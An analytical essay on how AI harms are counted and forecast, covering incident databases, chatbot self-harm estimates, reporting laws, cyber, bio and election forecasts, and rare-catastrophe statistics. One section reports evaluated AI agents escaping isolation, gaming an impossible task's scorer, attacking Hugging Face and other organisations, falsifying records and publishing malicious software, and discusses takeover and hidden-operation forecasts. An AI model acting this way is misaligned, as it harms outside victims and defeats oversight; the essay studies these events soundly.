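Automated-vehicle crashes can be counted without press coverage because American regulators require companies to report them. The regulators received 537 reports of crashes involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. In each year, that was more than the number of incidents the AIID recorded worldwide for all kinds of AI. Some crashes appear more than once in the reports, and most involved only property damage.

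Crash reports also allow a better estimate of the rate. Mengesha and colleagues put the distance driven at 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so reports fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 per million miles. The 2025 mileage is uncertain because they scaled it up from the mileage of one company, Waymo, using the average of two figures for its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. The second figure is Waymo's share of crash reports, not of miles. But the rate still fell with either figure alone, to about 4.4 with the first and 7.5 with the second.

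### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues similarly estimated how often a chatbot encourages thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or fails to discourage them, when American users raise the subject.

The incident databases helped very little. The AIID had two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Each 2024 record described one person, but the 2025 records together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because two were general reports about large numbers of users or chatbots. The OECD monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the team removed duplicates and general reports, one case was left for 2024 and three for 2025. The measured growth in the same harm was therefore threefold, sixfold, nearly tenfold or at least 5,000-fold, depending on the database and what one counts.

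The team therefore built an estimate from other data:

1. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025.
2. They took the 18% who live in the United States and scaled the number up to cover other chatbots, using OpenAI's share of web traffic. This gave 34 million users at the start and 243 million at the end.
3. They assumed that 0.15% of these users have a relevant conversation each week.
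4. They multiplied by the share of bad answers, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

The number of harmful conversations went up by two thirds, while the rate fell by 44%. (The paper prints the last division upside down, as 3/1.7, although the 0.55 it gives is about right.)

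The fall in the rate depends almost entirely on step 4. The number of users and the 0.15% affect harmful and relevant conversations equally, so they cancel out, except that busier months get more weight. The 0.60 for 2024 is an assumption, and the 0.33 for 2025 is a weighted average of the three percentages in step 4.

Those percentages come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which compared the company's old and new models on conversations that OpenAI described as challenging. A model that fails in 60% of hard cases probably fails less often in ordinary ones, so the estimate of millions of harmful conversations may be much too high. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts, but it was testing its own product and had an interest in showing progress. The 0.15%, also OpenAI's figure, would mean about 1.2 million people a week worldwide,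 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, which adds that OpenAI calls such numbers rough estimates. The calculation also counts bad answers rather than injuries, so it doesn't show how many people went on to hurt themselves.

The team also applied OpenAI's figures to every other company. OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so this assumption covered a growing share of conversations. Google, whose Gemini is the second most used chatbot, had published nothing comparable by May 2026. The direction of the result doesn't depend much on this assumption. If a third of the conversations in 2025 were with other companies' chatbots, and those still gave bad answers 60% of the time, the overall rate would have fallen to about 0.42 instead of 0.33.

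However, an average can hide a group for whom things got worse. Most of the widely reported suicides involve teenagers, and many teenagers use services such as Character.AI, whose chatbots play a character and tend to agree with the user. These services have far fewer users than ChatGPT, so the suicide rate among their users could have risen without much effect on the average.

The yearly totals also hide changes within 2025. On the team's assumptions, Americans had about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024, about 145,000 in July 2025 if use grew steadily that year, and about 29,000 in December 2025, when there were seven times as many users as at the start. Mengesha and colleagues concede that their method misses a rise and fall within a period. Here it makes the problem look as if it was still growing, when it had shrunk sharply by December.

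They classify the trend as "Mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing but harm per exposure is falling. They give this label a weight of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for "Unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "Escalating", which means that both are growing. To get these weights, they assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew many random combinations of harm and exposure values within these ranges and classified each one.

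By the paper's formulas, the rate falls clearly in about 82% of the combinations. The method then moves some of that weight to "Unclassifiable" because the direction is in doubt, so the 58.6% on "Mitigating" is not the probability that the rate fell. The factors of two and 1.5 are also rough guesses. With a factor of three for harm instead of two, the weight on "Mitigating" would drop to about 39%.

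### Incidents per use across the industry

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the trend for the most advanced AI systems as a group. Their analysis, by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, compares an incident index with a usage index from 2023 to 2025. The incident index averages growth in AIID records, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's own figures on abuse, such as banned accounts. The usage index averages growth in users, messages, text processed and business spending.

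Incidents roughly doubled each year. Usage grew by about 350% a year, which means it multiplied by 4.5. Incidents per unit of use therefore changed by a factor of 2/4.5 each year, and over two years by

(2/4.5)² ≈ 0.20

This is a fall of about 80%, but AI didn't necessarily become less dangerous, because the ratio depends on the detection probability as well as on how often things go wrong. The ratio would fall by 80% if AI became five times safer, or if AI stayed equally dangerous and the detection probability dropped to a fifth of what it was. Trout and colleagues suspect that the AIID misses more and more incidents as AI failures become routine and attract less coverage. This is very likely, since the database's hundred or so regular contributors can't easily keep up with use that more than quadruples every year.

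They recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two datasets each time, and it fell in 44 of them. The exception used only the companies' own figures, which barely cover 2023. This is good evidence that no single source produces the result, but it can't rule out a bias that several sources share.

The most like-for-like comparison uses only OpenAI's data. Between 2024 and 2025, its moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. Actions per message therefore fell by about 12%, whereas the combined indexes imply a fall of 56% a year. OpenAI may have become better at catching abuse, in which case the 12% fall understates the improvement. But the combined figure also depends on how one measures use, because business spending, which grew 25-fold in two years, counts double in the usage index.

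Even a real fall in incidents per use would not guarantee smaller losses, because each incident could cost more. Trout and colleagues warn that the worst incidents are getting bigger. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google, blaming false statements by its AI search feature for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. If incidents per use fell by 80%, a fivefold rise in the average loss would cancel the improvement, and a few enormous losses could cause that rise.

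Both findings suit a company with a commercial interest in AI insurance. A falling incident rate makes AI look insurable, and growing losses give customers a reason to buy cover. Several of the contributors work for insurers or brokers, and the report argues at length for a large market in AI insurance. These interests are a reason to check the figures, but not enough to dismiss them. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is "directional but not definitive" and covers only three years.

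### What companies have to report

Reporting laws can reveal harm even when no journalist notices it, as the crash reports do. According to a May 2026 review by Mengesha and colleagues, reporting laws written specifically for AI cover much less.

| | Who must report | What they must report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents | National authorities |
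| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Providers | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of leading developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | State authorities |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of leading developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | State authorities |

None of these laws requires anyone to publish the individual reports. In the EU, different authorities receive them, and none has to combine them. Mengesha and colleagues add that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. The two American laws are narrower still, and a single suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would not normally count under them as a catastrophe, a security breach or a loss of control. The team found no reporting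 duty specific to AI anywhere else, and doubted that these laws would add much to the public record.

Companies listed on American stock exchanges also have to tell investors about important risks, including those from AI. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents against the filings of the companies involved. In half the cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. The filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to elections or the news. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. The rules are based on what a reasonable investor would want to know, and an incident can do a lot of harm to the public without costing investors anything.

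## How have predictions of AI harm compared with tests and events?

How predictions, tests and events have disagreed varies by hazard. Forecasters mostly expected AI to become good at hacking and virology later than it did. Before the 2024 elections, they expected more deception than researchers later found. A few people foresaw that chatbots could harm some users' mental health, but developers' standard tests largely missed the problem.

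### Cyber attacks

In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that AI would make cyberattacks more frequent and more damaging over the next two years, mostly by improving familiar methods such as fraudulent emails. It thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. This forecast held up fairly well. According to the commentary *5 Takes on Mythos*, the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review for a group of governments, still treated the risk as largely hypothetical, while the 2026 edition described real cases. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune.

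The systems then improved faster than even their testers expected. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that an AI has to take over without human help. It estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete the range it used in April 2026.

| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | AI model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Small and weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
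| December | Stronger security, no planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Stronger security, no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 attempts |

The December results come from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with any true success rate above about 78%. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

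Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) likewise describes the institute as caught off guard. So AISI underestimated the next models even though it had designed the test and watched earlier models take it.

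The result has important limits. The AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so an ordinary customer couldn't expect the same performance. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had already acknowledged that its earlier ranges lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders, because models may soon solve every undefended range.

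These limits make the test easier than a real attack, so it is a weaker forecast of successful break-ins, but they don't explain the difference between the two OpenAI models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found a similar difference on challenges built from real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, although the newer model solved none at the top level of difficulty.

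Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview show how both test results and real-world counts can be misread. The company said the model was much better at both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two claims separately. On an index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics had thought it no better than GPT-5.5, partly because they had seen results for an earlier version and partly because both models scored near the top of the older tests.

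The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws found was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, when companies were using Mythos Preview to check their code. But they were also searching much harder, helped by up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. If effort had also risen by 262%, the number of flaws found per unit of effort would be unchanged, and the May figure would be no evidence of improvement in the model.

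Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used piece of software, and raised four false alarms. This is weak evidence against the model, since curl's maintainers had already used several other AI tools and there may have been few flaws left to find.

Real attacks have changed less than test scores. In May 2026, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quoted Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, as calling Mythos "a real technical advance", but he said the alarm went beyond what anyone knew about its use in practice. By September, Sanabria's *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) described good evidence that attackers used AI to write deceptive messages, copy websites and carry out parts of their operations. But Sanabria had seen no increase in attacks using flaws unknown to the software's makers,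 which had worried people most. He suspects that criminals don't need new flaws while old ones still work.

This is one practitioner's impression, and victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, but it is a plausible reason for the gap. The tests measure what a model can do, while the number of attacks also depends on what attackers find worth doing. Forecasts of ability were too low, but a forecast of attacks based directly on the test scores would probably have been too high.

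### The break-ins during tests

Some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 took place during evaluations. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

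OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they looked for ways to cheat. They soon found out how to produce the right answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about this scorer. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented the check.

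The investigation was independent but narrow. It covered only 7 to 13 July, but the break-in continued after that and also reached OpenAI's own systems. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The investigation did not examine OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous transcripts, and they say these agents were often unreliable.

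OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The company later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. In all four, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

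In July, Anthropic thought the models had simply believed their instructions. It withdrew that explanation in a fuller assessment in September, although the number of incidents had hardly changed. The models had seen plenty of evidence that the systems were real, and had tended to interpret it in whatever way let them continue. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger hints that the target was real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

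The first three incidents involved six runs, which Anthropic found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That is one break-in per 23,500 transcripts, but the search covered every transcript in which Anthropic thought internet access was possible, and most of the models may never have had it. A better estimate of the risk would count only runs in which a model could reach a real system and had no easier way to finish its task, and there were probably far fewer of those. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

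The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so the tests don't show how often they would attack a system they knew to be real. The 80% and the 1 in 23,500 are therefore both poor estimates of the risk in ordinary use, where, as Anthropic points out, people aren't telling the model to carry out a cyber attack and other safeguards are running.

The tests before release gave no warning of behaviour this serious. Anthropic had seen milder recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models, but it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. The evaluators were looking for dangerous skill and had set up the exercises on the assumption that containment would hold. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, reported by AISI,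 in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access, so the danger did not depend on a configuration error.

### An old prediction about agents

The idea that an AI might break into other computers to complete a harmless task came long before any system did so. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, even a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off, break into other machines and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. The robot wouldn't need to be hostile, because more resources help with almost any goal and a machine can't pursue its goal once it is switched off.

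The blog Don't Worry About the Vase (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, calls the July attack "exactly what has been predicted". But the attack surprised Ajeya Cotra, one of its investigators, who has studied AI risk for years. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) lists five things she had wrong beforehand, including the number of agents, their motive and their attempts to falsify their own records.

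Omohundro correctly predicted that agents would cross boundaries as a means to an end. His prediction that they would protect themselves held up less well, because some agents ended their runs early, giving up their own chance of success, to gather information for the others. One of Anthropic's models also stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, although it usually carried on when researchers re-ran the episode. Omohundro's theory also gave no timing or frequency for such behaviour, so another ten years without it would have been equally compatible with the theory. Forecasts of extinction debt have the same weakness.

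Later events weakened the opposite argument, which relied on the lack of incidents. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) compared predictions of AI catastrophe with the record up to November 2025. He found no sustained self-improvement, no "autonomous strategic awareness" and no lethal misalignment that resisted correction, and concluded that people should become more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe. Within eight months, hundreds of agents had organised an attack that nobody had asked for. The break-ins don't refute his conclusion, since nobody died and Anthropic's newer models behave better, but the record he relied on came from less capable systems, which mostly worked alone on shorter tasks.

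Cotra now extrapolates in the other direction, writing that the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating of six months earlier. Nobody can check that figure because there is no scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. She also expects that within about six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. That prediction has a date, so it can be tested, although a well-hidden operation would be hard to detect.

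### Biological weapons

Estimates of the risk from biological weapons come almost entirely from experts and tests because there are few events to count. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

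The experts expected AI to reach that level around 2030. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already reached it when the institute published the survey. On the test, o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities.

The experts had made two separate forecasts, and only the one about the date has been checked. An expert who learns that a model has passed the test five years early could conclude that the risk has risen (fivefold, if the survey is taken literally), or that the test was a worse measure of danger than it had seemed. The test is a set of written questions, and making a weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill.

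The best direct evidence about practical skill comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that resembled the steps of producing a virus. Half could use the internet and AI models, and the other half could use only the internet. About four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core series, compared with about five without it (6.6%).

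The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate with AI. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a pooled analysis suggested that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The range for that estimate was 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit.

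Tasks on a computer gave a different result from the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Both results can be right, because knowing an answer and carrying out a procedure by hand are different skills. Such results also go out of date quickly. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which were several generations old by the end of 2026.

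Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Unlike the tests, the report provides evidence that people attempt such misuse. It doesn't show how close anyone came to succeeding or whether the model would have made the difference, and it covers only Anthropic's own users. The experts were clearly wrong about when models would gain the ability, but it is still unknown whether they were also wrong about the risk.

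### Deception in elections

Forecasters can check warnings about elections sooner than warnings about biological attacks, because elections have set dates. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and the accompanying report singled out AI as a cause. Countries with about half the world's population were due to vote that year. The same month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the state's primary.

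Later studies found AI-generated fakes but little sign that they had changed election results. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London identified 16 that spread widely during the British election and 11 during the European Union and French elections combined. The researchers found no evidence that such material had altered the result of the American election, though they warned that they had little data on how it affected voters. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during the major elections of 2024.

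In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton found no intention to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Some candidates had used AI to translate their speeches, for example. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that people could have produced something similar cheaply without AI.

These figures include only the fakes that people noticed. Fact-checkers may never see a recording sent through private messages. Journalists gathered the 78 cases, so the sample favours fakes that attracted attention in countries they were watching. The AI Incident Database's search of Kosovo's news suggests how much people can miss elsewhere. But the missing fakes would overturn the result only if they were much more effective than the visible ones, and there is no particular reason to believe that.

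Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had predicted the outcome in October 2023, when they argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They pointed out that false stories were already plentiful and most people saw few of them, so making more would have little effect. People who warned of harm had extrapolated from how easy it had become to make a fake. But harm also depends on how many voters see the fake and how many change their minds, and AI had changed those numbers much less.

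This reasoning applies to fake images and recordings but may not apply to chatbots that argue with voters one at a time. In December 2025 a team led by Hause Lin published experiments in *Nature* in which people discussed an upcoming election with a chatbot that favoured one candidate. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about 10 points. A British study in *Science* the same month, with nearly 77,000 participants, found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

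These are large effects for political persuasion, but the participants had agreed to take part. A campaign would have to get undecided voters to hold a long conversation with its chatbot, and nobody has shown that this can be done on a large scale. The 2024 elections don't settle the question, because few voters had such conversations then. Forecasters who cite 2024 as proof that AI is harmless to elections would be repeating the earlier mistake in reverse, by applying a result about one technique to another.

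### Chatbots and mental health

People had been warning about the psychological effects of chatbots for almost fifty years before the first lawsuits. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, wrote in 1976 that even brief contact with a simple program could cause delusional thinking in normal people. In 2021 researchers at DeepMind listed excessive trust in humanlike chatbots among many risks of language models. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard made the most specific prediction in August 2023, suggesting in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might produce delusions in people prone to psychosis.

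In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper described the first reported death, that of a man who had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot about climate change. A 14-year-old in Florida died in February 2024 after months of attachment to a character on Character.AI, and his mother sued the company that October. The parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI in August 2025. Early warnings had described fairly well how such harm could happen, but none estimated how many people it would affect, so developers could easily give them low priority.

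OpenAI tested its models for bad answers about suicide and self-harm. But in April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more prone to *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI later admitted that its checks before release had not specifically measured sycophancy. Some of its testers had felt that something was slightly off, and their informal judgment proved a better guide than the tests, but the company went ahead because the scores were good and users in a trial had liked the new version.

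In August 2025 OpenAI said that its safeguards worked best in short conversations and could weaken in long ones. That October it added emotional dependence and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children to examine what such tests miss. The researchers judged that 409 had caused psychological harm, such as compulsive use (79 cases) and self-harm (69). They also judged which failure was most directly responsible for each incident.

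| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, designed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse, such as making sexual images of classmates | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own errors | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that model testing alone cannot anticipate the paths to harm that public reports about children most often describe. For companion chatbots, the main reason they give is that evaluators usually score one reply at a time. A conversation can foster dependence over several weeks even if no single reply breaks a rule.

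A good test score can be misleading even when the harm comes from individual replies. Suppose a model has a pass rate of 99.9%, giving a dangerous reply to one in every 1,000 messages on average, independently each time. A teenager who receives 100 replies a day would get about three dangerous ones a month on average, and would have only a 5% chance of getting none in a month.

However, the table is weaker evidence for Jiao and colleagues' conclusion than it looks. Two members of the team coded each incident from news reports and agreed only moderately about the main failure, so the team calls those results provisional. Some of the coding also depends on what one expects of a model. When Snapchat's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, the team counted it as a failure of deployment. One could equally say that the model should have refused, and that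 a better test of the model would have caught the problem.

The 409 cases also do not measure harm from chatbots alone. Some involve other systems, such as TikTok's recommendations of videos about suicide. The best-known chatbot case, the Florida teenager's death, is missing because Jiao and colleagues classified it as a physical harm. They also emphasise that dependence that develops in private rarely reaches the news, so the most common harm may be one of the least reported.

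They recommend testing whole sessions instead of single replies. Developers can do this with simulated users, but must assume how a lonely 14-year-old would respond after three months, because testing this on a real child would be unethical. For slow harms like this, much of the evidence will probably have to come from people already using the product.

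## What does a record without a catastrophe tell us?

Nobody has yet traced an epidemic or the collapse of a power grid to AI, and people who think the danger is exaggerated often point this out. A clean record is usually weaker evidence than it seems, because it can rule out frequent catastrophes but not rare ones. It is weaker still if AI use is growing quickly, or if a few enormous events would account for most of the harm. Nuclear power is a useful comparison because American engineers calculated the chance of a meltdown before their commercial reactors had had one, and the world has since had enough accidents to test the calculation, though experts disagree about how many there have been.

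### The rule of three

Suppose catastrophes occur independently of one another, at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance of having none in T years is e^(−λT), which shrinks as λ grows. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the rate that would leave the record clean only 5% of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/T

By the *rule of three*, *n* years without a catastrophe rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*n* a year. Four such years therefore rule out only rates above about 0.75 catastrophes a year. If catastrophes happened once every two years on average, there would still be a 14% chance of seeing none in four years. Ruling out rates above one a century would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

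Four years without a catastrophe are consistent with a rate of one in 50 years, but also with the catastrophe being impossible. The record alone isn't enough to distinguish between the two, so the upper limit it places on the rate is not a forecast.

Doctors use the same rule for side effects. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular reaction, the upper limit on its frequency is 1 in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule in the medical literature back to 1975 and notes that drug regulators require it. The paper also warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

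When a study reports zero side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Thoroughness matters for AI too, because people would notice an epidemic but might never learn that a chatbot had helped to start it. If investigators would recognise AI's part in only half of the catastrophes it contributed to, four years with none recorded rule out only rates above 1.5 a year.

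### When use keeps growing

The rule of three assumes a constant rate, which is unrealistic for a technology whose use is growing fast. Suppose that the risk is proportional to use, and that use multiplies by 4.5 every year, as Trout and colleagues estimated for the most advanced AI systems. Four years of use then amount to

1 + 1/4.5 + 1/4.5² + 1/4.5³ ≈ 1.28

years at the latest volume. The upper limit becomes 3/1.28, or about 2.3 catastrophes a year at that volume. If use grows 4.5-fold again, the limit for the following year is above ten. A longer record would hardly help, because at this rate of growth even an infinitely long one would equal only 1.29 years at the latest volume.

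This is only an illustration. The limit is too high if each use has become safer, as some of the incident data suggest, and too low if newer and more capable systems are more dangerous. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that standard calculations of the time between failures are insufficient for AI, because new releases and further training keep changing how a system makes decisions.

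The clean record gives very little reason to expect fewer than two AI catastrophes a year. Hardly anyone believes there will be that many, but the reasons for expecting fewer have to come from other knowledge, such as what attackers want or how well defences work.

### When a few events do most of the damage

A record can also mislead when it contains plenty of events. In many fields the largest losses are so much bigger than the typical ones that they dominate the total. Statisticians call such distributions *heavy-tailed*. A common example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

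P(loss > x) = x^(−α), for x of at least 1

A lower tail index (α) means a heavier tail. If α is 1.1, the median loss is 2^(1/1.1), or about 1.9, but the mean is 1.1/0.1, or 11. Half of the expected loss comes from events larger than 1,024, and only one event in 2,048 is that large. A record of 100 events has about a 5% chance of including one. Records without one have an average loss of about 5.5, half the true mean.

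Fitting a curve to the 100 losses doesn't solve the problem, because the estimated index would typically be off by about 0.1, and even a smaller error can greatly change the mean. With an index of 1.05 instead of 1.1, the median hardly changes but the mean rises to 21.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) covers 174 nuclear accidents since 1946, and the Fukushima disaster of 2011 accounts for nearly 60% of the total damage. Without it, the average loss per accident would be less than half as large. The official severity scale doesn't reflect this because it stops at level 7, and Fukushima would need a level of 10 or 11 for its rating to match its cost.

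The same analysis estimated a 50% chance that an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island, the 1979 American meltdown, would occur within ten years. The industry's list of significant accidents has no entry after 2011, so apparently none occurred, but a single outcome can't show that a 50% forecast was wrong.

Nobody has enough data to estimate a tail index for AI losses, but there is a plausible reason to expect a heavy tail. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one flaw could harm thousands of customers on the same day.

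### Calculating an accident that had never happened

In 1957 the US government asked experts how likely a severe reactor accident was. They estimated the chance at about 1 in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Officials admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

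The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors, later tried to calculate the risk instead of relying on opinion. When its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) appeared, reactors of the type the study examined had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only rates above 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The study, directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, some 300 times lower than that limit.

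The team used two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with a first failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A *fault tree* starts with an unwanted result, such as the failure of the emergency cooling, and traces it back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Engineers had records of how often pumps and valves fail, so they could calculate the failure rate of a whole system that had never failed.

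In an example with invented numbers, a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years. The emergency cooling needs a valve, which fails 0.1% of the time, and at least one of two pumps, each of which fails 2% of the time.

1. Both pumps fail: 2% × 2% = 0.04%
2. The cooling fails: 0.04% + 0.1% = 0.14%, ignoring the tiny overlap
3. The core melts by this path: 1/1,000 × 0.14% = 1.4 in a million per reactor-year

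The study examined thousands of such paths, then combined the probabilities of those that led to a melt.

The first line of the example assumes that the pumps fail independently. If both depend on a power supply that fails 1% of the time, the cooling fails about 1.1% of the time and the answer rises eightfold. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) shows how wrong this assumption can be. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion.

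A tree can also omit a sequence of failures. Rasmussen's team conceded that nobody could prove they had considered every sequence, but thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one. Critics disagreed, and after an outside review the NRC stopped treating the study's overall risk figures as reliable. According to the NRC's history, the study's summary presented its low probabilities "with an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty". A reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down in 1979, less than four years after the study was published.

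### Two accidents or ten?

The world's reactors have now run for more than 20,000 reactor-years, which should be enough to check a figure of 1 in 20,000, although the result depends on what counts as an accident.

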